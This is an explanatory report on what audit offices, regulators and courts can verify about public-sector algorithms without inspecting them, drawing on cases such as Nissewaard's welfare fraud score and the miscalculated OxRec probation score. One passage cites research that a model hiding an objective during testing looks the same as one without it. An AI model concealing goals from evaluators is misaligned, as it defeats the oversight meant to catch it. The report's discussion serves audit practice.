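# What oversight bodies can verify about an AI system's fairness, training data and reliability without inspecting the model

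## Verification and the kinds of evidence an oversight body can ask for

Public agencies use AI systems to select benefit claims for investigation, judge passport photographs and forecast where crime will happen. Audit offices, inspectorates, regulators and courts check those systems from outside. They mostly ask whether a system treats groups of people fairly, whether its makers had the right to use the data they trained it on, and whether its outputs are reliable. They often have to answer these questions without seeing the system's parameters or code, so what they can establish depends on the other evidence they can get.

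An auditor may have to certify a risk score using only the files of the benefits agency that bought it from a company. Such a score ranks welfare recipients by the estimated chance that they are breaking the rules. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard had a file of this kind in the summer of 2020. It included a data protection impact assessment, which European privacy law requires before high-risk processing of personal data, written by three municipal officials (Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg, 2020, *DPIA Data analyse opsporing misbruik en fraude Participatiewet*). The company had described the data and modelling steps in Totta Data Lab's *Technische documentatie voorspelmodel bijstandsfraude* (2020). The Utrecht Data School had also done an ethics review and recommended no changes, a first among the more than 30 public bodies it had reviewed. Gemeente Nissewaard's *De FG over gebruik algoritmen*,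 a statement of 5 August 2020, gives the conclusion the municipality's data protection officer drew from this evidence, which was that Nissewaard met the requirements and used no data that could lead to unfair outcomes for particular groups.

By July 2021, Nissewaard had decided to stop using the score. The municipality had commissioned an investigation, and TNO, a Dutch research institute, found that the program gave different outcomes for the same input. TNO also found it hard to check whether Totta had met the substantive and procedural requirements, including transparency. State Secretary Wiersma reported both findings to parliament in *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The two assessments could differ this much without anyone having lied. The officer had specified that the conclusion rested on what the officer knew at the time, and reading documents is unlikely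 to reveal that a program gives the same person two different scores.

### Who does the checking, and of what

An oversight body is an outside institution that checks an agency or company. Wiersma named the municipal council, the national data protection authority and the courts as Nissewaard's oversight bodies. The data protection officer does not count as one because the post, though independent, is inside the municipality. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) sort audits by the auditor's tie to the audited organisation. Staff carry out first-party audits, hired contractors second-party audits, and organisations with no contract third-party audits. They warn that contractors may cater to their clients' interests. This does not always happen. Nissewaard commissioned TNO, whose findings ended the municipality's project.

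The agency is the public body that uses the AI system, and the supplier is whoever built it. The UK's National Audit Office observes in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that a model's developers are almost never the people who own it within the decision process. Knowledge can get lost between developers and owners. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) covered two organisations that had outsourced development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. An auditor who depends on such an agency's files cannot get information from them that the agency never had.

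An AI system includes the model, which is the trained function that turns inputs into outputs, along with its software, data feeds and human users. In Nissewaard the model turned a recipient's data into a score. The system also included the municipality's data exports, the quarterly ranking, and the enforcement officers who opened the files at the top. A fault in any of these can change who is investigated. The European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) recommends that an end-to-end audit inspect the system as it is actually implemented.

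### Five kinds of evidence

Almost every oversight body can get process documents, such as policies, impact assessments, contracts, minutes and descriptions of who is responsible for what. An audit based on these documents and interviews, without testing the model, is a process audit. Hartmann and colleagues note that academics and civil society groups depend on voluntary access and sometimes get only documentation. Even that documentation may be deliberately incomplete. Nissewaard left the full list of decision trees out of its impact assessment, and the data protection officer defended the omission under Dutch privacy law, arguing that a complete list would help people commit fraud more cleverly.

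Outcome records are logs of what went into the system in real cases, what it returned and what happened afterwards. The agency holds them, if it keeps logs. For most people, the record of what happened afterwards is often missing. Nissewaard's officers used to go through about 2,300 files a year, at three hours each. Once they used the score, they opened only the ten highest-ranked files each quarter, or forty a year. An auditor can use such records to calculate how often a high score led to a real finding, but not how many rule-breakers the score missed, because officers did not open the lower-ranked files.

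With query access, often called black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs for the model and observe its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car. Unlike outcome records, query access lets the auditor try cases that have not yet come up or enter the same case twice. Repeating a case may be enough to catch a fault like Nissewaard's. Anyone can query a public chatbot, but outsiders can query a risk score that runs in a back office only if the agency or supplier lets them or the law compels it. Cen and Alur consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more.

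Some of the further evidence is in the model's internals: its parameters (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the intermediate values on the way to an output) and its code. Full access to these is called white-box access, and partial access is called grey-box. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes who usually has which kind. Developers' own teams have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box, regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers and users have only black-box. This probably overstates the access available for public-sector scores. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities about their welfare risk scores, only Rotterdam handed over the model, the source code and the training data, after formal and informal records requests and months of negotiation.

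Development records are the training data, the training code, the logs and the results of internal tests. Access to such records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, can expose choices that are hard to reconstruct from outputs. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed algorithm, in which one objective around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. The company's own data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Suppliers normally keep such records to themselves. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product.

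### What it takes to verify

To verify a property is to have evidence that a system without it could not have produced under stated assumptions, except with a stated small probability. The term is commonly used more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), for example, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, a definition that does not specify how strong the confirmation must be.

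A thought experiment shows what the stricter definition requires. Two benefits agencies, North and South, buy a risk score from the same supplier. Their files contain word-for-word identical impact assessments, divisions of responsibilities and technical descriptions of the training data. The supplier trained a separate model for each agency on the same data, but started the training from different random numbers. North's model flags 4% of single parents and 4% of everybody else. South's model flags 8% of single parents and 4% of everybody else. An auditor who has only the files must reach the same verdict on equal treatment for both agencies, and that verdict will be wrong for one of them. The auditor therefore cannot verify from the files how either model behaves.

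Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can produce many models, which may differ substantially in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It also occurs with a given training procedure or model architecture. An auditor could avoid the problem by obtaining the data, the code and every random choice, then repeating the training exactly, but would then hold far more than an agency's files.

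The same test applies to any kind of evidence, which is whether a system with the property and a system without it could both have produced it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this test to argue against relying on query access to rule out hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Files are better for exposing faults than for ruling them out. The Netherlands Court of Audit could establish that the Dutch police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. That is a defect in the process, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are biased.

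Auditors often provide assurance, which is a stated degree of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of it for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with query access and some internal information, and they take the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can reveal glaring problems, but not intentional concealment or a gap between documentation and practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor can thus give "limited assurance" in good faith without strictly verifying anything. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance fragile when an independent party cannot reproduce the check or when the structure of the evidence does not support the claim, though they add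 that such a claim may well be true.

Plausibility is weaker still, because a tidy file may be nearly as common among unfair systems as among fair ones. Suppose nine in ten fair systems have a tidy file and six in ten unfair systems do too. An auditor who started out 50% confident that a system was fair would be 60% confident after seeing its tidy file. The file could verify fairness only if almost no unfair systems had one.

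Compliance is a separate matter because it depends on what a rule requires. An agency with a duty to assess privacy risks complies by assessing them properly, whatever the model then does. Seth and Sankarapu similarly distinguish legal sufficiency from the feasibility of verification, since a provider can satisfy a statute with self-attestation and documents even when the underlying claim is hard for others to check.

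Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only on strong evidence. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, a test that finds no violation is weak evidence of compliance, because tests on small samples usually find none. To verify compliance, the auditor has to presume non-compliance and collect enough evidence to reject it. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, calls for enough data for statistical significance but does not specify which presumption auditors should start from. Cen and Alur point out that employers have a reason to release as little data as possible if auditors presume compliance.

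### Fairness, data legitimacy and reliability

Fairness, in the sense an auditor can measure, is a pattern in outputs. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a stated rate. One common requirement, which Cen and Alur give under the name statistical parity, is

|share of group 1 selected − share of group 2 selected| ≤ η,

where η is the largest gap the rule tolerates. South's gap is 8% − 4%, or four percentage points, so it fails if η is three points and passes if η is five. An auditor can also compare error rates. The Dutch research report *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the number of false positives divided by the number of actual negatives, which for a fraud score means the share of honest recipients whom the system flags. The choice of rate has to come before the audit, since a system can pass on one and fail on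 another. Once somebody has made that choice, Seth and Sankarapu regard tests of behaviour as sufficient evidence on bias, with no need for internals. It also follows that the Nissewaard officer's argument, that Totta received no data on nationality, ethnicity or religion, concerned the wrong kind of fact. It described inputs, and a score can burden one group more heavily without any field that names the group.

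Training data are legitimate if whoever collected and used them had a legal basis, licence or consent, and did so for a permitted purpose. No model output can change whether that happened. The Dutch benefits agency UWV placed cookies on its websites, collected visitors' IP addresses and used the data for its fraud algorithm, according to NL Times' *Benefits agency re-examining 460 fraud cases over illegally collected data* (2023). UWV had no legal ground for the collection, and it had to re-examine 460 cases in which it had fined people, stopped their benefits or demanded money back. It would have lacked that legal ground even if every score had been accurate. Suppose two agencies trained identical models on the same log of website visits, one with the visitors' consent and the other without it. The models' outputs and internals would match, so an oversight body could tell the two cases apart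 only with evidence about the collection.

Reliability is the rate at which a system produces acceptable outputs in use. Most of that use is still to come, so an auditor has to estimate the rate from a sample of cases.

The AUC, also written AUROC, measures how well a score separates two classes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If two recipients who broke the rules score 0.9 and 0.4, and three who followed them score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the rule-breaker has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not show how many people an agency will wrongly investigate once it picks a cut-off.

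A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimated rate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Totta reported that one change to its training labels raised the average number of correct cases among the ten highest scores from five to six. If the ten cases are treated as independent draws, the interval for a single list runs from roughly 26% to 88% with six correct, and from 19% to 81% with five. One such list cannot show that the change improved the model. If 600 of 1,000 were correct, the interval would narrow to between 57% and 63%. Even then, it accounts only for random sampling error, and applying it to next year's recipients assumes that they resemble those in the sample.

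## Process audits: what checking the agency establishes

In a process audit, the auditor examines what the agency decided, what it wrote down, which checks it carried out and who is responsible for the results. Audit offices in the Netherlands and the United States have audited government AI largely this way.

### From inventory to finding

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework of 31 practices for organisations that use AI, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO included a practice only if at least two independent sources considered it important. Each practice comes with questions to ask and an audit procedure, which is usually to collect documents, review them and then interview the people involved. The Netherlands Court of Audit developed its own framework in 2021,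 in consultation with many government organisations, because the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms.

Before applying either framework, the auditor needs an inventory of the AI systems in use. Agencies usually compile it themselves. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who had criticised the city's AI governance in 2023, found three years later that the city still had no complete inventory. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, listed 126 active uses in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were research projects exempt from it, so the public could see at most 61. GAO found that even the full inventory left out some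 of the ways the IRS was using AI. An auditor who selects systems from an incomplete inventory will not examine the ones it omits.

Some systems are missing because the agency does not regard them as AI. New York State's Department of Motor Vehicles exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, though the state's technology office disagreed, according to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

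The auditor then chooses which systems to examine. The Dutch auditors picked nine algorithms, each from a different organisation, looking for those with a large impact on citizens and businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They considered only algorithms in current use, and wanted a range of policy areas and a mix of simple and complex algorithms. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the share of the nine that failed can't be used to estimate the share that would fail across the Dutch government.

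The auditor next needs criteria, which are the requirements the agency will be held to. They can come from a law, a policy, a contract or a framework such as GAO's. Some say little about a subject they cover. GovTech reports that New York State's AI policy ran to eight pages and had two sentences on managing bias. Others allow exceptions. An IRS governance policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, but lets a senior official certify a high-impact pilot project to proceed without one or more of the minimum risk management practices. An auditor who finds the signed certificate has to record that the IRS followed its policy, even though the practice is absent.

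Once the criteria are settled, the auditor collects documents and interviews staff. Under GAO's procedure, the auditor checks who is responsible for a system by collecting organisational charts and the charters of governance boards, reviewing whether they define and delegate the roles, and asking managers whether they understand those roles. To check for bias, the auditor collects the agency's performance results and its account of how it reduced bias, reviews whether the system performs differently for different groups, and interviews developers, lawyers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates. If the agency never measured performance by group, the auditor has no such results to review, but learns something from their absence. A participant in the expert forum behind GAO's framework said that an organisation that professes concern about gender discrimination but deliberately records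 nothing about gender is plainly not testing for it.

GAO distinguishes testimonial evidence (what people tell the auditor), documentary evidence and physical evidence (what the auditor directly inspects or observes). Documents can support or contradict testimony, and interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down.

A control is a step that management builds into its work to prevent or catch errors, and an auditor can test whether it operates. Suppose an agency requires a manager to approve every change to a model. The auditor first checks that the rule exists and would work if people followed it, then draws 25 changes at random from the change log and looks for an approval for each. If all 25 were approved, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most about 11% of the logged changes lacked approval. If the share were higher, a random sample of 25 would include at least one unapproved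 change more than 95% of the time. This meets the strict definition of verification, provided that the log is complete and the approvals are genuine. However, the test doesn't show whether the changes improved the model, because a manager can approve a change that makes it worse.

GAO's framework goes beyond a process audit when it covers the parts of a system. Auditors should also collect the models, code and operating parameters, and run test cases through the models to see whether the results are reproducible and accurate. GAO therefore advises agencies to require access to data, models and parameters in their contracts with suppliers. If a contract does not provide this access, an auditor may have to rely on documents and interviews.

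The audit ends in findings, each of which compares what the agency does with a criterion. The auditor usually adds recommendations and may later check whether the agency has followed them. When the New York comptroller's office followed up on its 2023 recommendations to the city, it found that the city had only partially implemented them as of April 2026. For instance, the city had started a risk-assessment process, but on a "consultative or voluntary basis".

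### What auditors found

In its 2022 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine algorithms it examined met all the basic requirements. One decides automatically whether someone is medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers, and one checks the regularity of benefit payments. A pass means that the organisation met the framework's requirements, but it does not show what share of medically fit people the fitness-to-drive system turns down.

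The other six fell short. Six of the nine organisations, presumably the same ones, did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Anyone with unauthorised access could corrupt or delete data, and three of the organisations exposed to this risk award housing benefits, assess state pensions and pay out Covid-19 business support. The passport-photograph office could not independently check its supplier's algorithm and had also failed to assess the consequences for data protection. The Court warned that the lack of a check could lead to discrimination. The audit established that the office could not detect a faulty algorithm, but it did not determine whether the algorithm was faulty.

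The state secretary responsible for digitisation acted on the findings immediately, but the Court described the responses of the police and the migration service as particularly worrying. The Court did not conclude that agencies should switch off algorithms that fail. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

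The New York State comptroller's audit of April 2025 covered the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation, and the Office for the Aging. It found no inventory of the state's AI systems, and none of the four agencies had periodically reviewed whether their systems were accurate and free of bias. The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls but had no formal plan to reduce bias or measure the system's error rate, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025). GovTech adds that the department's contract with the supplier did not address bias. A biased system could subject some prisoners to unwarranted investigation.

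The supplier told the auditors that it had taken steps against bias, but they could not verify whether those steps worked. To check, they would have needed something like the system's output for a set of recorded calls with known contents, from speakers with different accents and dialects. The department had no error rate to give them. Their finding was therefore about the department, which was relying on an assurance it had not tested.

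Procurement explains some of these gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, and 44 contracts and agreements awarded between 2018 and 2025. GAO chose the 13 for variety and does not generalise from them. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had bought a generative AI tool that helped write plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. They used an existing contract to meet their deadlines, and its terms did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, told GAO that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold suppliers to account. An auditor who later finds such a requirement missing cannot recover the test results it would have produced.

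FEMA also used a model that assessed structural damage from aerial images. Its officials had noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected problems in regions unlike those in its training images. They did not document the problem with dwellings, and FEMA kept the supplier on for another 12 months. GAO's auditors learned of that problem by talking to the officials and would have missed it if they had read only the file. FEMA has since retired both tools.

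IRS staff, by contrast, told the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration that they had been checking the quality of the data for their AI uses. In September 2026 the inspector general reported that only one of five cases had documents describing the testing, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority. They accepted the recommendation to standardise and document the checks.

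An agency can also keep records that are of little use. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the same inspector general found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable, which limited the agency's ability to tell whether its chatbots were working. An audit that checked only whether performance data existed would have missed this problem.

### Missing controls and complete files

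A process audit can establish that a control is missing. If an agency's rules require a bias test before deployment and nobody can produce one, the agency has broken its rules, even if the model behaves well. A complete file is weaker evidence because it describes what the agency did, while people usually want to know how the model behaves.

An audit can find that a record is missing without establishing that the check was skipped. At the IRS, the inspector general could establish that four cases had no testing documentation, but the staff may well have done all the work they described. The inspector general would have needed further evidence, such as system logs with no trace of the work, to establish that nobody had tested the data. Even if a check was skipped, the model may still be fair and reliable.

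How much a missing file should lower an auditor's confidence that a model is fair depends on how common missing files are. In the earlier example, finding a tidy file raised that confidence from 50% to 60%. On the same figures, one in ten fair systems and four in ten unfair ones have no tidy file, so its absence lowers confidence to 20%. If few agencies keep test records, and seven in ten fair systems and nine in ten unfair ones lack them, a missing record lowers confidence only from 50% to about 44%. A complete record raises it to 75%, more than the tidy file did but still far from verification. These last figures may be closer to the situation at the IRS, with four of five cases there undocumented.

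An auditor can find an agency's documents complete and in order even when they don't match the system. The supplier may have described the model wrongly, or the agency may have tested one version and installed another. The description can also be correct but the installation faulty, as happened at the Dutch probation service.

An auditor may also read an accurate file and miss the harm. GAO's framework summarises a study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, of a model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had excluded race from the data and used health care spending as a stand-in for health care needs. Black patients tend to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores than their health warranted. An auditor could have read about both choices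 in the technical specification. The exclusion of race would have looked reassuring, and only an auditor who knew about the difference in spending would have been alarmed by its use as a stand-in for needs. To establish the bias, the researchers needed scores and health records, which showed that Black patients were at higher risk of poor health than White patients with the same score.

Companies have also commissioned process audits. Auditors examined AstraZeneca, a drug maker, and HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, without testing either company's models. Such an audit can still help the company, for instance by exposing unclear responsibilities or risks that nobody had considered. But an applicant can't learn from it whether HireVue's software scores people like them lower than others. New York City's hiring law requires that kind of comparison, which can't be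 made without the software's outputs.

For training data, however, documents are often the best evidence. A missing licence can be decisive, but auditors who find one on file still have to check whether the developers used only the data it covers.

### The case for auditing the agency

Process audits can cover many systems. A federal count found 3,611 AI uses in the US government, 445 of them high-impact. The White House's Office of Management and Budget applies that label when an AI output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights and human safety. If testing one system took a team four weeks, a single team would need about 34 years to test all 445. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed for its procurement review also said limited access to technical experts, such as data scientists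 and software engineers, was a problem. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services vary so much.

A process audit probably costs less per system than a technical one, because audit offices already have people who can read contracts and interview managers. It can still take a long time. GAO's review of the 13 acquisitions, which also covered government-wide purchasing, ran from October 2024 to April 2026.

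A process audit can also establish who is responsible for correcting a model's faults. A test can show that a model wrongly flags too many people, but somebody then has to be able to correct it. If the agency and supplier have not agreed who that is, as in two of the Dutch cases, each can leave a fault to the other. An auditor can discover this missing agreement by reading the contract and conducting a few interviews, but not by querying the model.

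The best argument for process audits is that systems change after a test. Suppliers update their models, and conditions stop matching the training data, so a test result covers only the model and conditions at the time of the test. GAO gives the example of a system trained on traffic patterns from 2019, which might have been of little use in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. An auditor can check whether the agency has a rule for retesting after each update, a limit on how far performance may drift, and a person with the authority to stop the system. If those controls work, they continue to protect people long after the audit. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, told GAO that it runs performance tests on leading AI models over time, partly to decide whether new versions justify their higher prices. A process auditor could check that these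 tests took place and that somebody acted on the results.

Caputo (2026) proposes to give process audits legal weight by having courts defer to agencies that have undergone one, which means accepting an agency's judgement without deciding the matter afresh. The practical case for this is that judges rarely have the expertise to assess a model and see disputes one at a time, whereas an auditor can look at how an agency manages a system across all its cases. The prospect of deference would also give agencies a reason to submit to audits and put their records in order.

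Caputo admits, however, that courts cannot check whether the documentation is accurate. If the auditor did not check it either, the court is relying on the agency's own account. That account may rest on the supplier's, as it did for the corrections department in New York. The auditors there at least reported that they could not verify the supplier's claim. If they had only noted that a bias policy existed, a court would have received the claim as though auditors had checked it.

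Deference would also change agencies' incentives to produce tidy files. Suppose it raised the share of agencies with unfair systems that had a tidy file from six in ten to nine in ten, the same as for agencies with fair systems. Finding a tidy file would then leave an auditor's confidence in fairness at 50%, where it started, so courts would learn less from the files even though the paperwork had improved.

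The admission weakens some arguments for process audits more than others. The argument from responsibility holds up best, because a court can at least question an official who signs a false statement. The argument from changing models is more vulnerable, because a retesting rule protects nobody if the agency records tests that it never ran, or ran on a different version. Auditors can reduce this risk by asking for the raw test outputs along with the summary, and by repeating some of the tests.

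Auditors could do this without testing every system. Suppose that 15% of the files on the 445 high-impact uses were materially wrong. If auditors chose 20 uses at random and compared each file with the running system, they would have about a 96% chance of drawing at least one wrong file, though recognising it would depend on the quality of the comparison. If they did find one, they would not know which of the other files were wrong, but neither they nor a court could still take the paperwork at face value. To make the comparisons, they would need the kind of access that FEMA's officials and New York's auditors lacked.

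After a process audit, a court could reasonably defer on whether the agency followed its procedures. But a person who challenges a benefit decision or a fraud investigation is often disputing whether the system treated their case correctly, and the audit gives the court little reason to defer on that.

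## A documented model that was wrongly installed: the Dutch probation service

Three organisations make up the Dutch probation service. They advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether treatment or a ban on visiting certain places would lower the risk of another offence. Since 2018 they have based part of that advice on OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the OxRec score between January and October 2025. It reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the service's software had calculated the score wrongly since the tool was introduced, although the model was public and its developers had tested it on Dutch data.

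### How OxRec computes a risk

A probation worker answers thirteen multiple-choice questions about the person. The questions cover sex, age, marital status, education, work, income and neighbourhood, the length of any detention, present and past violent offences, and problems with alcohol, drugs or mental health. Each answer has a weight that raises or lowers a total. In the calculation for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A formula then turns the total into a probability. The worker sees four probabilities, which are for any reoffending and for violent reoffending, each within one year and within two.

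The weights come from Sweden. Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, followed 47,326 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used 37,100 of them to estimate how strongly each trait went with a new conviction, and the rest to test the result. Before introducing the score, the probation service asked the developers to check it on Dutch data. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, applied it to 9,072 Dutch prisoners and 6,329 people on probation. It predicted far too many offences, because 44% of the Dutch prisoners reoffended within two years, against 59% in Sweden. The researchers therefore adjusted the formula and published one version for prisoners and another for non-prisoners. For any reoffending within two years, both versions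 have the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(m × (w − 0.0392)),

where w is the total of the weights, S is the share of people expected not to reoffend when w − 0.0392 is zero, and m stretches or shrinks the effect of the weights. For prisoners, S is 0.4450 and m is 0.8604. For non-prisoners, S is 0.5612 and m is 0.7741. The constant 0.0392 stands in for a question about migration background, which the Dutch version leaves out. If a person's weights add up to zero, the prisoners' formula gives a risk of 54.3% and the non-prisoners' formula gives 42.9%.

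The software also sorts the two-year risks into categories. For any reoffending, a risk below 30% is low, one from 30% up to 50% is medium, and anything higher is high. For violent reoffending the boundaries are 10% and 30%. The person in the example would therefore count as high-risk after a prison term and as medium-risk otherwise.

Workers see the result just before they make their final judgement, and must give reasons if they depart from it. Their judgement matched the score in 78% of cases, though the Inspectorate could not establish how often they would have reached the same judgement without it. A training podcast told them that their own assessment was as reliable as a coin toss. Staff who believed this were unlikely to take an odd result as a sign that the software was wrong, and the software did not show them the weights.

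### What the documents showed

An auditor reading the file on OxRec in 2024 would have found much of it in order. The formulas and weights were public, researchers had tested the model on more than 15,000 Dutch people, and the probation service stated in every advisory report that it had used OxRec and what the model had predicted.

The clearest gap was that the service had no data protection impact assessment for OxRec. It had written one for its advisory work as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms. This broke European privacy law, though an assessment of OxRec would probably not have exposed the software faults, just as the one in Nissewaard did not. By February 2026, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, recorded that the service had carried out an assessment and was repeating the Dutch validation. The service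 also paused its use of the score to make repairs.

The service did not regard OxRec as AI, because the model does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate disagreed and classed it as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. The dispute is reasonable, since the model is fairly classical statistics, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses it to explore where statistics ends and AI begins. The Inspectorate asked the service to list its algorithms rather than its AI, which avoided the problem that arose with New York's facial recognition software, and the service listed seven.

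### Three faults in the software

The Inspectorate read the program code, the functional design and the version history, and found three faults that had been there since 2018.

In the first error, the software applied the prisoners' formula to people who had not been in detention and the non-prisoners' formula to people who had. This made the estimated risk too high for the first group and too low for the second.

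The second fault was that the software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not having been detained. On its own, this would have applied the wrong formula to these people, but because of the swap the software applied the right one.

The third error was a wrong number in the calculation for any reoffending. Drug misuse should have added 0.571 to the total, but the software added 0.512, so the risk scores of people who misused drugs were slightly too low.

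### How much the faults changed

To estimate the effect, the Inspectorate calculated the risk twice for every possible combination of answers, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it.

| Risk category from the service's software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

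The effect on violent reoffending was smaller because the two formulas give closer results for it. For a person whose weights add up to zero, they give 21.7% and 18.2%, both medium risk.

These are shares of more than 2.9 million simulated combinations of answers, not of real people. A full set of combinations contains rare answers as often as common ones. Three of the four detention lengths on the form are six months or longer, and the swap lowered the risk for those detentions. In the Dutch validation sample, however, 76% of prisoners had served less than six months. The simulation therefore probably contains a far larger share of long detentions than the service's real caseload, and it may well exaggerate how often the risk came out too low. If the service has kept the answers its workers entered, it could run the correct formula on them and count the real errors.

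The shares also combine the effects of the three software faults with those of two choices that the developers had published. The Dutch version has no question about migration background, and gives everybody 30.75% of the weight for it because that was the share of Swedish prisoners with such a background. It also treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The first choice helps to explain the Inspectorate's finding that the calculated risk was never correct, because each person should get either all of the weight or none of it. The resulting error is usually small.

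The Inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), gives a different figure, stating that the risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations. A member of parliament repeated "a quarter" in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de staatssecretaris* (2026). The full report does not support the number or the word "recommendations", because the Inspectorate did not investigate how the score had affected the advice.

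Seena Fazel, who led the development of OxRec, thought the Inspectorate had overstated the problem. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he reported that a simulation of 100,000 people found an average difference of about 1%. An average difference can be small even when individual errors are large, if errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the Inspectorate's simulation of any reoffending, 75% of the risks were too low, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the rest were too high, by 6.2 points. These errors average about five points in size but partly cancel, leaving a net underestimate of about two points. Fazel's figure may reflect a more realistic mix of people, which would count in its favour.

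Nobody has shown how the errors affected sentencing. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, a written exchange in parliament, the state secretary answered that there were no known cases of the score demonstrably leading to a heavier punishment. That is weak reassurance, because the Inspectorate had not looked for such cases. The Inspectorate did find 97 published judgments that referred to OxRec's estimates.

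### Weaknesses in the model itself

Even with correct software, the service would have had a mediocre predictor. In Sweden, Fazel and colleagues measured an AUC for violent reoffending of 0.75 within one year and 0.76 within two. Among their Dutch prisoners, the two-year AUC was 0.68, which means that when a prisoner who violently reoffended was paired with one who did not, the model ranked the reoffender as higher risk about two times in three.

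Part of the decline may come from applying weights estimated with Swedish definitions to variables that are defined differently in the Netherlands. Eleven of the thirteen variables differ in this way. For example, in Sweden a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch service also counts volunteering and caring for children.

The Inspectorate also objected that the weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, while the service applies them to Dutch suspects who may never have been in prison. Fazel replied that the model did not rely on old Swedish data, since his team had revised it for the Dutch population. Each is right about a different part of the formula. The values of S and m come from Dutch data, which brings the average prediction into line with the Dutch reoffending rate. The relative weights are still Swedish,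 so drug misuse has the same weight relative to unemployment as it did in Sweden. The researchers had planned to re-estimate the weights if the simpler adjustment failed, but they decided that it had worked well enough.

They also disagreed about severe mental illness. Fazel expected leaving it out to have a minimal effect, because no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have such a condition. This is a fair argument about the average effect, but the score still underestimates the risk of the people in that 3% because it leaves out their condition.

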